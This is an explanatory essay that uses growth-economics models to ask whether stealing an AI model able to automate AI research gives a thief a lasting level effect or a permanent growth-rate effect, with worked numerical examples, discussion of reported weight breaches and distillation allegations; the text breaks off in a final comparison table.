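# Level effects and growth-rate effects of stealing an AI model that automates AI research

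## What does a thief gain from a stolen model that can do AI research?

A research-automating model is an AI model that can do most or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, including proposing a change to a training method, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. The company that trains the model (the owner) can use it to speed up work on its next model. A rival company or a state that steals it (the thief) could try to do the same.

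The thief might make a one-time gain and then progress at the pace it would have had anyway, or it might progress faster permanently. Growth economics, which studies why some economies keep getting richer, has distinguished these outcomes for decades. It calls the first a level effect, meaning a lasting proportional gain that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, and the second a growth-rate effect, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Which of them a theft would bring depends first on what the thief has stolen.

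### Weights, know-how and compute

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as the parameters that represent what a model knows. Anyone with the weight files and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight"; others keep the weights on their own servers and only let customers send requests and receive answers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper you take home, while the company behind a closed model controls your dealings with the helper. A thief who steals closed weights has a copy that the owner can't monitor, stop from doing a task or switch off.

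Algorithmic know-how is a different asset from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights to "algorithmic insights", which it defines as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. Some insights concern training itself, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or better ways of cleaning data. Others apply once a base model exists, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. A third group makes finished models cheaper or better to run, and includes scaffolding, the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and works through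 long tasks.

Researchers can measure a developer's know-how by how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed standard. The less it needs, the higher its software level, which growth models of AI write as A. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the required computing power halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means the software level roughly tripled each year. This growth comes from research effort, R, the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experiments.

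Computing power ("compute") has three uses that matter for a theft. Training compute produces a final model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, usually at smaller scale. Inference compute runs finished models. Stealing the weights saves a thief only the training compute for that one model. The thief still needs inference compute for as long as the copies run, experiment compute to test the copies' ideas, and all the training compute for any successor.

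### What the thief can do with the weights

The most direct gain is extra research labour. The thief can raise R by running as many copies of the model as its hardware allows and setting them research tasks. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post described by its author as hastily written, Banerjee considers an attacker's possible motives and finds several of them weak. For example, Banerjee argues that selling access to the public would not pay, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Banerjee does see decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. In the post's example, a hypothetical GPT-8 makes OpenAI's research five times faster. An attacker who deployed a stolen copy internally would get the same fivefold uplift, and a lagging country would find it much easier to leapfrog its rivals.

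A thief who copies the model file does not necessarily get the fivefold speedup, because that figure measures the model together with the owner's chips, code and staff. With a tenth of the owner's inference compute, the thief can run only about a tenth as many copies. The figure also doesn't show how long the speedup would last. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, a permanent rise in research effort may produce a one-time gain rather than permanently faster progress, and growth models differ on this point.

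A thief who steals a model's weights learns little about how the owner made it. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture but not much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go slightly further, noting that access to weights can expose some of the innovations behind them. But the thief cannot tell from the weights how the owner chose and prepared the data, what order the training stages came in, or which earlier attempts failed and why. So the theft immediately raises the capability the thief can use, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't teach the thief how to train a successor, and the thief still has the old model when the owner releases a better one a year later.

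Banerjee points out an exception. If the owner trained the model on internal documents, or if the model kept learning while in use, the weights may contain the owner's secrets, and the thief could get at them by asking the model. A commenter on the post was sceptical, saying that current frontier models do not recite the methods used to build them and doubting that their training data includes such material. For general commercial models, the commenter seems more likely to be right. A model that automates research is a harder case, because its developer has a good reason to train it on the internal research code it will work on.

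According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an adversary who steals a model's weights can deploy its capabilities immediately, without further research, while one who steals a research insight has nothing to deploy but can apply the insight to one model generation after another. Their example is an adversary who learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, and who could then have improved every language model it went on to train. They conclude that certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model.

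The distinction between level effects and growth-rate effects does not match the distinction between stolen weights and stolen insights. Suppose an insight halves the compute needed for training. It does so for every later model, but the factor stays at two, and a constant factor is a level effect however many generations it lasts. The advantage may also be temporary, because it ends once the thief would have found the insight anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shelf life among the properties of an insight, meaning how long before newer methods supersede it or someone else finds it independently. They also write that the advantage in their illustration would have compounded across generations, but in the growth economist's sense it compounds only if the better models help to make further discoveries.

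RAND's contrast between weights and insights fits a model that serves as a product. If a model can automate research, a thief who steals its weights can run copies to rediscover the owner's methods or find others. How far weights can be turned into insights this way is an open question. The RAND team compared the two by argument and did not try to quantify what any particular theft would be worth. The team does note that a training recipe has value only for someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The same condition applies to a recipe that a stolen model works out for the thief.

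The thief may also gain nothing for a while, because a weight file does not run by itself. It needs software that puts the numbers into the right structure and performs the right operations on them, and a model that does research also needs its scaffolding. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one respondent estimated that getting an unfamiliar model running would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties its design contained. The same respondent recalled that Google's published Gemma models took a decent-sized effort to get working properly, even with a paper describing them and a faulty implementation to start from. Another respondent thought that the file alone would reveal much of the design.

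These are guesses from a forum, and a range that extends to millions of person-years is too wide to be much of an estimate. But the thread makes the same practical point as Banerjee, that an attacker who can take the weights has probably also taken part of the code or many of the algorithmic secrets. "Stealing the model" may therefore mean taking only the weights, taking the weights and the software needed to run them, or taking both along with much of the owner's know-how. The thief learns much about building the next model only in the last case.

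### Three paths after the theft

In this example, the thief's software level would have doubled every year without the theft. Economists call a path with a constant growth rate balanced growth. The table compares this path with three that could follow a theft at year 0. All the figures are invented, and those in brackets are ratios to the no-theft path.

| Year | No theft | Fading gain | Level effect | Growth-rate effect |
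|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 (1.5×) | 3 (1.5×) | 3 (1.5×) |
| 2 | 4 | 5 (1.25×) | 6 (1.5×) | 9 (2.25×) |
| 3 | 8 | 8.8 (1.1×) | 12 (1.5×) | 27 (3.4×) |
| 4 | 16 | 16.8 (1.05×) | 24 (1.5×) | 81 (5.1×) |

A fading gain is a percentage lead over the no-theft path that shrinks towards zero. With a level effect, the thief's software level stays a fixed percentage above that path, 50% in this example, but goes back to doubling every year. With a growth-rate effect, it keeps tripling every year, so the percentage lead keeps growing.

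The first row shows no gain anywhere because the software level measures how well the thief can make models, which has not changed on the day of the theft. The capability the thief can use does jump that day. Taken alone, that gain lasts only until the thief's own models would have matched the stolen one.

The three paths are identical after one year, so an observer who saw the thief's software level triple in the year after a theft could not tell which path it was on. Absolute gaps are also misleading. In the level-effect column, the thief's margin over the no-theft path grows from 1 to 8 between the first year and the fourth, but its software level is still 1.5 times what it would have been. Measuring the gap in time is more intuitive. A factor of 1.5 equals about seven months of progress at the no-theft pace. Under a level effect, the thief stays seven months ahead of where it would have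 been. Under the growth-rate effect, it gains another seven months every year and is about 28 months ahead by year four. By then, the fading gain has shrunk to less than a month.

### Ahead of whom?

All of these gains are relative to what the thief would have achieved without the theft. It would have continued its own research, and it could have downloaded any open-weight models that other developers published. The theft adds less when those models are better. Banerjee observes that frontier weights are not worth much at the margin if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months.

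The thief's gain can also be measured against the owner's path, and the result can be different. With the figures in the table and an owner that starts at a software level of 4 and also doubles it every year, a level effect lifts the thief from a quarter of the owner's level to three eighths, where it stays. A growth-rate effect takes the thief past the owner during the fourth year, which ends with the thief at 81 and the owner at 64. But the owner has the research-automating model too. If the model also lets the owner triple its level every year, the owner reaches 324 by year four and the thief, at 81, still has a quarter of the owner's level despite its permanently higher growth rate. Conversely, a thief that steals repeatedly may stay close behind the owner without ever speeding up its own research.

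### Reported thefts

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of a stolen frontier model as of December 2025. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the member of Congress for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for information on the security measures that protect them. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the US lead in AI with a single click.

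The letters are requests for evidence and contain none themselves, and Alper adds that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. Khanna's warning also concerns only the day of the theft. A thief that has the owner's best model does match the owner that day in the capability it can use. Whether it would still match the owner two years later depends on which of the three paths the thief is on.

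The clearest later case of outsiders reaching model weights is from October 2026, when intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks said that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's bulletin, specifies unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group. The weights came from customers' unfinished models, not from a frontier developer's research-automating model, and nobody has suggested that the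 intruders wanted them for research.

### Distillation

Most of what officials and companies have called the theft of AI models is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distill their own most advanced models into lighter ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. The dispute is over developers who collect a competitor's outputs in bulk, against its terms of use, to train a rival product.

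A thief with the weights has the whole model for as long as it wants to run it, whereas a distiller gets only an imitation of the teacher in the areas where it has collected outputs. The distiller has to train the student itself, with its own compute and engineers, so it must already know how to train a model, which is the skill that stolen weights do not supply. It also depends on the owner, who can block the traffic after detecting it, or use a research-automating model only in-house, which leaves no outputs for outsiders to collect.

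In 2026, Fox News reported Anthropic's claim that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused actors based mostly in China of extracting capabilities from US models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

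On 8 September the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

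It is harder to say how much of that progress comes from distillation. The accusers are the companies' competitors and the competitors' government, and evidence that someone collected outputs does not establish how much those outputs contributed to a finished model. For example, *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, published by Business Today, reports that OpenAI detected a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which allegedly began on 1 July 2026, and linked a core group of the users to Moonshot. OpenAI said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems or breached a database. The article raises the possibility that the outputs helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the surge in requests that OpenAI described came on 24 and 25 July, too late to have shaped the model as released.

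The three agencies credit distillation with much shorter development times and lower training costs. Even if they are right, the companies may have gained only a level effect. A developer may be able to build each model in half the time and for half the money because another company has already produced the teacher, but that advantage could last only as long as the developer has access to new teachers. A growth-rate effect would require the developer's own research to find improvements at a permanently faster rate, which shorter development times and lower training costs do not establish.

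## Do more researchers raise the growth rate or only the level?

Economists first separated level effects from growth-rate effects when they studied saving. In 1956 Robert Solow concluded that a country that starts investing a larger share of its income grows faster only for a while. More investment gives workers more machines, so they produce more. But each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and a bigger stock takes more investment to keep pace with a growing workforce. Income per person ends up on a higher path and then rises only as fast as technology improves, at a rate that Solow took as given.

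Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, generalized this result into a distinction between level effects and growth effects. In Solow's theory, a society that saves more is richer in the long run but doesn't grow faster. Lucas put capital's share of US national income at about a quarter, which implies that doubling the saving rate would eventually raise income per person by about 26% (own calculation). With Lucas's figures, half of this adjustment would take about eleven years.

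A level effect can look like a growth-rate effect because the adjustment is slow. Lucas considers an inefficiency that reduces a country's output by 5%, which he calls enormous. If the country removes it gradually over ten years, growth is half a percentage point higher for a decade and then returns to its old rate. In this theory, removing trade barriers has a level effect, so Lucas thought economists who credited freer trade with long periods of rapid growth had a puzzle to explain.

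Solow's theory can't show what additional researchers would do, because nobody in it produces the technology. That takes an equation for research.

### An equation for research

Most of the later dispute concerns two exponents in one equation:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for an AI developer is its software level, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. R is research effort. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall.

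The exponent λ determines how much the flow of discoveries increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling R multiplies the flow by 2^λ, which means twice as many discoveries if λ is 1 but only 41% more if λ is 0.5. The increase can be less than proportional because, for instance, researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent β describes how earlier progress affects later progress. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

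growth rate of A = θ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, the same research effort always yields the same percentage growth. If β is 1, a developer that has doubled its software level gets half the percentage growth from the same effort. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers find new ones, but not enough for the same effort to keep yielding the same percentage growth.

Economists devised the equation for whole economies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, with A as the software level. The same reasoning applies, but the values of λ and β for an economy may be quite wrong for AI research.

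### Romer's model and Jones's reply

Paul Romer's 1990 model sets β to 0. Growth then equals θ · R^λ, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever, and adding researchers has a growth-rate effect. Having ten times as many researchers permanently multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ, which is 10 if λ is 1 and about 3.2 if λ is 0.5.

Romer's starting point was that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at the same time. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a review of these models, gives the example of the Volkswagen Beetle, which somebody had to design only once, however many cars the company built. A stolen model is also nonrival, since the owner still has it. Nonrivalry explains why a larger research workforce can benefit everyone, but it doesn't make β zero. β is zero only if doubling A makes each researcher exactly twice as productive in absolute terms,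 which Jones points out is a very specific requirement.

The requirement also implies that the growth rate rises with the number of researchers, so a growing population should bring ever-faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and modified Romer's model so that β is above 0.

With β above 0, the growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth formula:

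long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

When A is the level of software, r is the returns to software research. If r is one third and research effort grows by 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year. If research effort stops growing, A still rises, but by a shrinking percentage each year. Since the share of people who do research can't rise forever, growth in Jones's model ultimately depends on population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because research produces the growth but something outside the model sets its long-run pace.

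The formula contains the growth rate of R, not its size. Suppose research effort jumps tenfold and then goes back to growing at its old rate. The growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 10^λ, as in Romer's model. But because A now rises faster, further percentage gains get harder sooner, and the growth rate gradually returns to its old value. The extra growth ends when A^β is 10^λ times what it would otherwise have been. A itself is then 10^r times what it would have been, so the tenfold increase has produced a level effect.

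### The record of research and growth

Long-run US growth is evidence against β = 0. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) reports that US income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, growth fell from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970. Meanwhile, the population grew greatly, and the share of it doing research grew even faster. In Romer's model with λ at 0.5, research effort would have had to rise by only about a quarter to produce the whole increase from 1.75% to 1.95% (own calculation). It actually rose far more, and *New results and a model of scale effects on growth* treats the lack of acceleration as an established fact across developed countries.

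But national totals don't rule out the possibility that a fixed team working on one product produces steady growth, and that the economy doesn't speed up because additional researchers work on additional products. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing growth in efficiency with research effort within individual products and industries. If β were 0 within a product or industry, constant effort would have kept efficiency growing at a constant rate. They found that effort had to keep rising to hold growth steady, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

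Computer chips are the best-known case. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months (Moore's Law), while the research workforce behind it grew one fifth as fast. At those rates, the workforce doubles about every seven and a half years while the pace of improvement stays the same, so the percentage improvement per researcher halves over that period (own calculation).

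The same figures imply an r of about 5 for chip research, because chip efficiency doubled five times for each doubling of the workforce. Bloom and co-authors estimate an r of about one third for the economy as a whole. If β is above 0, more researchers bring only a level effect, and its size depends on r. A tenfold rise in research effort eventually makes technology about 2.2 times better than it would have been if r is one third, and 100,000 times better if r is 5 (own calculation).

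The figure for chips is probably too high, since it is calculated as if the industry's own researchers produced all of the progress, including any that came from discoveries elsewhere. The figure for the whole economy may be too low, at least for AI researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Correcting for this raises r from one third to about three fifths, so a tenfold rise in effort yields a gain of about 4 instead of 2.2. Adding copies of one capable model doesn't cause that decline, because every copy is equally able.

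These comparisons also give r but not λ and β separately. An r of one third could come from a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.3, or from a λ of 1 and a β of 3. A tenfold rise in effort leads to the same final gain under either pair. But under the first pair, growth initially rises by only about a quarter, compared with tenfold under the second, and the gain takes roughly ten times as long to arrive (own calculation). For a thief that wants results within a few years, that difference could matter more than r.

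### The second wave

Some growth economists accept that Romer's model fails but reject the conclusion that policy and incentives can't affect long-run growth. Starting in 1998, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others built what they call Schumpeterian models, after Joseph Schumpeter, whose account of capitalism centered on new firms displacing old ones. Trammell calls these models second-wave endogenous growth.

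They distinguish improving a product from inventing a new one. How fast a product improves depends on how many researchers work on it. A larger population creates a larger market, so more entrepreneurs find it worthwhile to launch a product of their own, over which each has a monopoly. Suppose 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 10 products. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers and 20 products, still with 100 researchers each, so every product improves at the same rate as before. Consumers gain from the greater variety, but that gain is a level effect.

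If a larger share of the same population goes into research, the growth rate can rise. With 2,000 researchers on the original 10 products, each product improves faster for as long as the extra researchers stay. Schumpeterian models thus allow a growth-rate effect, which comes from research effort per product line rather than total research effort.

Jones objected in his 1998 review that these models require the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, researchers per product increase and growth accelerates, the same problem as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, researchers per product fall, and long-run growth depends on population growth, as in Jones's own model. These models also require β to be 0 within each product line, which Bloom and co-authors later found to be false.

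Defenders also have some evidence. Ji and Seater (2019) list several studies from 2006 to 2011 that they regard as strong empirical support. One, by Laincz and Peretto, found that the number of US firms has grown in proportion to the population and that the number of research workers per firm has stayed roughly stable. This supports the proportion Jones questioned, but it doesn't show that a fixed team can keep improving one product at a constant rate.

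Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) give the best answer so far to that problem in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*. They accept that each product gets harder to improve until its maker runs out of ideas, but argue that new products restore the opportunities for improvement. Film cameras advanced from simple boxes to reflex models until little was left to improve. Then the digital camera arrived, with sensors and software that engineers had barely begun to work on. As long as such replacements keep coming, the economy can grow at a constant rate even though each product line gets harder to improve, as Bloom and co-authors found.

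This works only if each new product starts at a quality proportional to the current average. If new products started at a fixed quality, the gains from improving old products would be lost when those products disappeared, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their model would then become semi-endogenous again. When they fit the model to US data, a 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point. They describe the exercise as an illustration and not a rigorous measurement. They say the debate has lasted since the 1990s because economies adjust so slowly that it is very hard to show whether an incentive has changed the growth rate or only the level.

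Another possibility is that researchers have become less effective, while research itself hasn't become much harder. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his 2025 paper on these models, mentions Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and cultural change are to blame. If that is part of the explanation, estimates based on past research overstate β for researchers who don't have to deal with the red tape.

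### What automation does in second-wave models

Trammell's paper also identifies a previously unnoticed problem. If growth depends on researchers per product, a society could grow faster by abandoning most products and concentrating its researchers on the rest. In almost all second-wave models, shrinking the range of products fast enough would produce unlimited output in very little time. A 2026 working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, calculates that permanently returning to the product variety of early modern times would be worth as much as a hundredfold level effect. Trammell finds this implausible, partly because any country, or even a single firm, could have tried it.

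Trammell sees two ways out, which lead to very different forecasts for automated research. One is that adding researchers to a single product soon stops helping, as in Young's original model. There may be a maximum rate at which a given production process can be improved, however many people or machines work on it. In his example, perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Automating research would then raise the rate of progress to that limit but not beyond it. The 2026 working paper calls this assumption empirically questionable.

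The other option is to accept the conclusion and suppose that economies have wasted most of their research on needless variety. Automated researchers could then achieve extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less likely. His best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per unit of research effort.

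Automation might also fail to speed up growth in these models because it can weaken firms' incentive to invest in innovation. A firm invests in an innovation because it expects to profit until somebody improves on it. If automated research makes improvements arrive faster, each innovation earns money for a shorter time. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partly automating research lowers growth.

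### A sudden multiplication of the thief's research workforce

Suppose a thief runs enough copies of a stolen model to raise its research effort tenfold, this effort then grows at the same rate as it would have without the theft, and λ is 0.5. In Romer's model, the thief's software level grows about 3.2 times as fast as it would have without the theft, for as long as the copies keep working. In Jones's model, growth also starts out about 3.2 times as fast but falls back to its old rate, and the thief's software level ends up 10^r times what it would have been.

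Jones's model allows a lasting growth-rate effect if the theft changes how fast research effort grows, not just how large it is. Before the theft, the thief's research effort grew mainly as fast as the thief could recruit people and obtain computing power for experiments. Afterwards, the thief can add researchers by adding chips. If its stock of chips grows faster than its staff would have, its research effort may grow faster too, and so will its software level, but only while it keeps adding chips. Copies of the stolen AI that improve themselves could also raise the growth rate of research effort.

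The second-wave prediction depends on what the copies work on. In a market economy, cheaper research also attracts new firms with new products. Long-run growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues depends on the cost of inventing a product relative to the cost of improving one. If AI researchers made both ten times cheaper, the growth rate would stay the same and the economy would have more products (own calculation). But a thief that wants better AI can put all its copies on the same few problems, and a state can do so without worrying about how long each discovery stays profitable. If the number of research lines is fixed, the original second-wave models predict a growth-rate effect, as Romer's does, unless extra researchers on one problem soon stop helping.

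The strongest evidence against a permanent rise in the growth rate comes from Bloom and co-authors, who found that percentage gains kept getting harder to achieve in sustained research on particular products. Such research is closer to a thief's research on AI software than the growth of a whole economy is. The thief's copies of the model could escape this pattern by discovering new approaches to AI that leave fresh room for improvement, as digital cameras did for photography. A single jump in the number of copies would bring such discoveries sooner, but it would raise the growth rate permanently only if each new approach were no harder to find than the last.

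## What happens if the stolen model never improves?

In the simplest case, the stolen model stays as it was at the time of the theft. The thief runs copies of it, and their discoveries raise the thief's software level, A. But the thief never replaces the copies with better AI researchers, so better software doesn't speed up research.

Such a frozen workforce would still raise the thief's growth rate permanently in Romer's model, but not in Jones's, where β is above 0. In Jones's model, stealing the owner's discoveries, such as its training methods, raises the thief's A at once without adding researchers. Stealing a model that automates research adds researchers but leaves A unchanged at first. These gains are easy to confuse because both make the thief's next model better than it would have been, but the gain from stolen methods fades, while the gain from extra researchers can last.

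### Stolen know-how

A little algebra shows why. Multiply both sides of the research equation by β·A^(β−1). The A on the right cancels, and the left side becomes the rate at which A^β rises:

d(A^β)/dt = βθ · R^λ

Adding this up from the theft (time 0) to a later time t gives:

A^β(t) = A^β(0) + βθ ∫ R^λ dt

The first term on the right is the thief's starting point, and the second is everything its researchers have added since. Stolen know-how raises the first term but doesn't change the second, so the thief's advantage in A^β stays the same size. As the total grows, that advantage shrinks towards zero as a share of it.

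The thief has skipped the work of making some discoveries, so its researchers now have to look for harder ones. Without the theft, they would still be working through the easier discoveries and making faster percentage progress.

A worked example requires a growth rate for the thief's research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that frontier developers' software level and research effort both roughly triple each year, which implies an r of 1. They call this calibration very rough, and a thief's research effort may well grow more slowly than a frontier developer's. The simplest pair of exponents with an r of 1 is λ = 1 and β = 1.

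With these values and no theft, the thief's software level goes from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and 81 over four years. Suppose instead that stolen know-how multiplies the level by nine on the first day, which is equal to two years of progress. This adds 8 to the starting level, and that 8 never grows, so the level goes from 9 to 11, 17, 35 and 89. The ratio of this level to the no-theft level falls from 9 to 3.7 after one year, then to 1.9, 1.3 and 1.1 (own calculation). Measured in time, the thief's lead shrinks from two years to about 14 months, then to seven, three and one.

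The lead fades this quickly because research effort is growing so fast. Groth (2016) solves an equation of the same form for constant research effort in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, a lecture note on growth theory. With constant effort, A rises without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, it rises by the same absolute amount each year. If the thief's research effort had stayed at its initial level, the ninefold lead would still be about 2.5-fold after four years (own calculation).

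This calculation measures all know-how on one scale, so a stolen discovery makes the next one harder to find, just as the thief's own discovery would. That won't hold for every discovery. One that doesn't affect later discoveries could keep its full value until the thief would have found it anyway.

### Stolen research labour

Suppose instead that the theft multiplies research effort by m, now and in every later year. The starting term in the equation stays the same, but the additions are m^λ times as large. As the additions accumulate, the starting term becomes a smaller share of the total, so A^β tends towards m^λ times its no-theft value. A therefore tends towards m^(λ/β), or m^r, times its no-theft value.

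If the thief was on a balanced growth path before the theft, with research effort growing at rate g, its gain at time t is (own calculation):

A with theft / A without theft = [m^λ − (m^λ − 1) · e^(−λgt)]^(1/β)

The right-hand side is 1 on the day of the theft. It approaches m^r as the exponential term decays and growth returns to its old rate.

With m = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the thief's software level reaches 21 after one year, 81 after two and 261 after three, compared with 3, 9 and 27 without the theft. The theft therefore multiplies the level by 7 after one year, 9 after two and 9.7 after three, and this multiple tends towards 10. Nearly all of the extra growth comes early. The level rises 21-fold in the first year, 3.9-fold in the second and 3.2-fold in the third, compared with threefold every year without the theft.

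A tenfold gain equals about 2.1 years of progress at that rate. Without the theft, the thief's research effort would have taken the same 2.1 years to grow tenfold, so the theft puts its research effort 2.1 years ahead immediately and its software level 2.1 years ahead in the long run. In general, the lasting lead in time is ln(m)/g, which doesn't depend on λ or β (own calculation).

Jones derives the same level effect for a whole economy in the survey *Growth and Ideas*. As a historical example, Jones (2002) reports that the share of US workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. With an r of one third, that would eventually make technology about 44% better than if the share had stayed constant (own calculation).

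A series of such level effects can look like a permanently high growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports a calculation by Jones that income per person grew by about 2% a year over the past 75 years, of which population growth explains only 0.3 percentage points. The rest came from better education, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase forever. A thief could likewise sustain unusually fast progress by repeatedly multiplying its research effort, but stealing one frozen model multiplies it only once.

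The conclusions in this section require β to be above 0, but not every study finds that it is. Almeida and colleagues report that Klüppel and Knott (2023) measured research productivity more directly than Bloom and co-authors did and found no evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Their estimates put β slightly below 0, between about −0.02 and −0.24. They suspect that research productivity has fallen for other reasons, such as worse research practices within firms. If they are right and the same holds for AI software, even a frozen workforce would permanently raise the thief's growth rate. But Groth points out that a β below 0 makes growth explosive, reaching infinity in finite time, so it could describe reality only for a while.

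### A fixed number of copies

For a tenfold multiplier to be permanent, the thief's research effort in every later year must be ten times what it would have been without the theft. In the example, its effort without the theft would have tripled annually, so the number of copies must triple annually too, and a single large batch is not enough. The thief can do this with a frozen model, but only if its supply of chips grows at the same rate.

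A thief who fills one data centre with copies and stops there adds a fixed amount to its research effort. If the copies are worth nine times the thief's initial effort, and the rest of its effort triples every year, the thief starts with ten units of effort instead of one. After a year it has 12 units instead of 3, so the copies multiply its effort by 4 rather than 10. The multiplier falls to 2 after two years and 1.3 after three. The gain in software peaks at about 4.3 times towards the end of the first year, then falls to 3.2, 2.1 and 1.5 times after two, three and four years (own calculation).

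A frozen model on fixed hardware therefore gives the thief only a fading gain. The copies keep making discoveries, but they account for a shrinking share of the thief's research. The example assumes that the copies' work simply adds to everyone else's. If human researchers get more out of each copy as their own numbers grow, the gain will last longer.

### A date brought forward

The lasting gain of m^r also assumes that the thief would never have had a comparable model without stealing one. That is unlikely, because scarce AI performance soon becomes cheap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in its collection *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to do AI research, but if the cost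 of that ability fell at anything like the same rate, a stolen model wouldn't remain exceptional for long.

Suppose the thief would have built an equally good model itself after two years. The theft multiplies its research effort by ten during those two years, so its software level, A, reaches 81 instead of 9. From the third year on, the thief would have the tenfold multiplier even without the theft, so research effort and the amount it adds to A each year are the same on both paths. Both gain 180 in the third year, which brings A to 261 with the theft and 189 without it. A is therefore 9 times as high with the theft as without it after two years, 1.4 times after three, and 1.1 times after four.

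This lead fades faster than the equal lead from stolen know-how because the no-theft path now also climbs with a tenfold workforce. The know-how lead was still 3.7 times after one year. Otherwise the mechanism is the same. Once the thief would have had the extra researchers anyway, the only remaining effect of the theft is the discoveries they made early, which are a one-time addition to A^β.

The table compares the four cases, with λ = β = 1 and research effort tripling every year. Each entry is the thief's software level divided by its level without the theft (own calculations).

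| Years after the theft | Know-how worth a factor of 9 | Tenfold effort, permanent | Fixed number of copies | Tenfold effort, two years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 7 | 4.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 9 | 3.2 | 9 |
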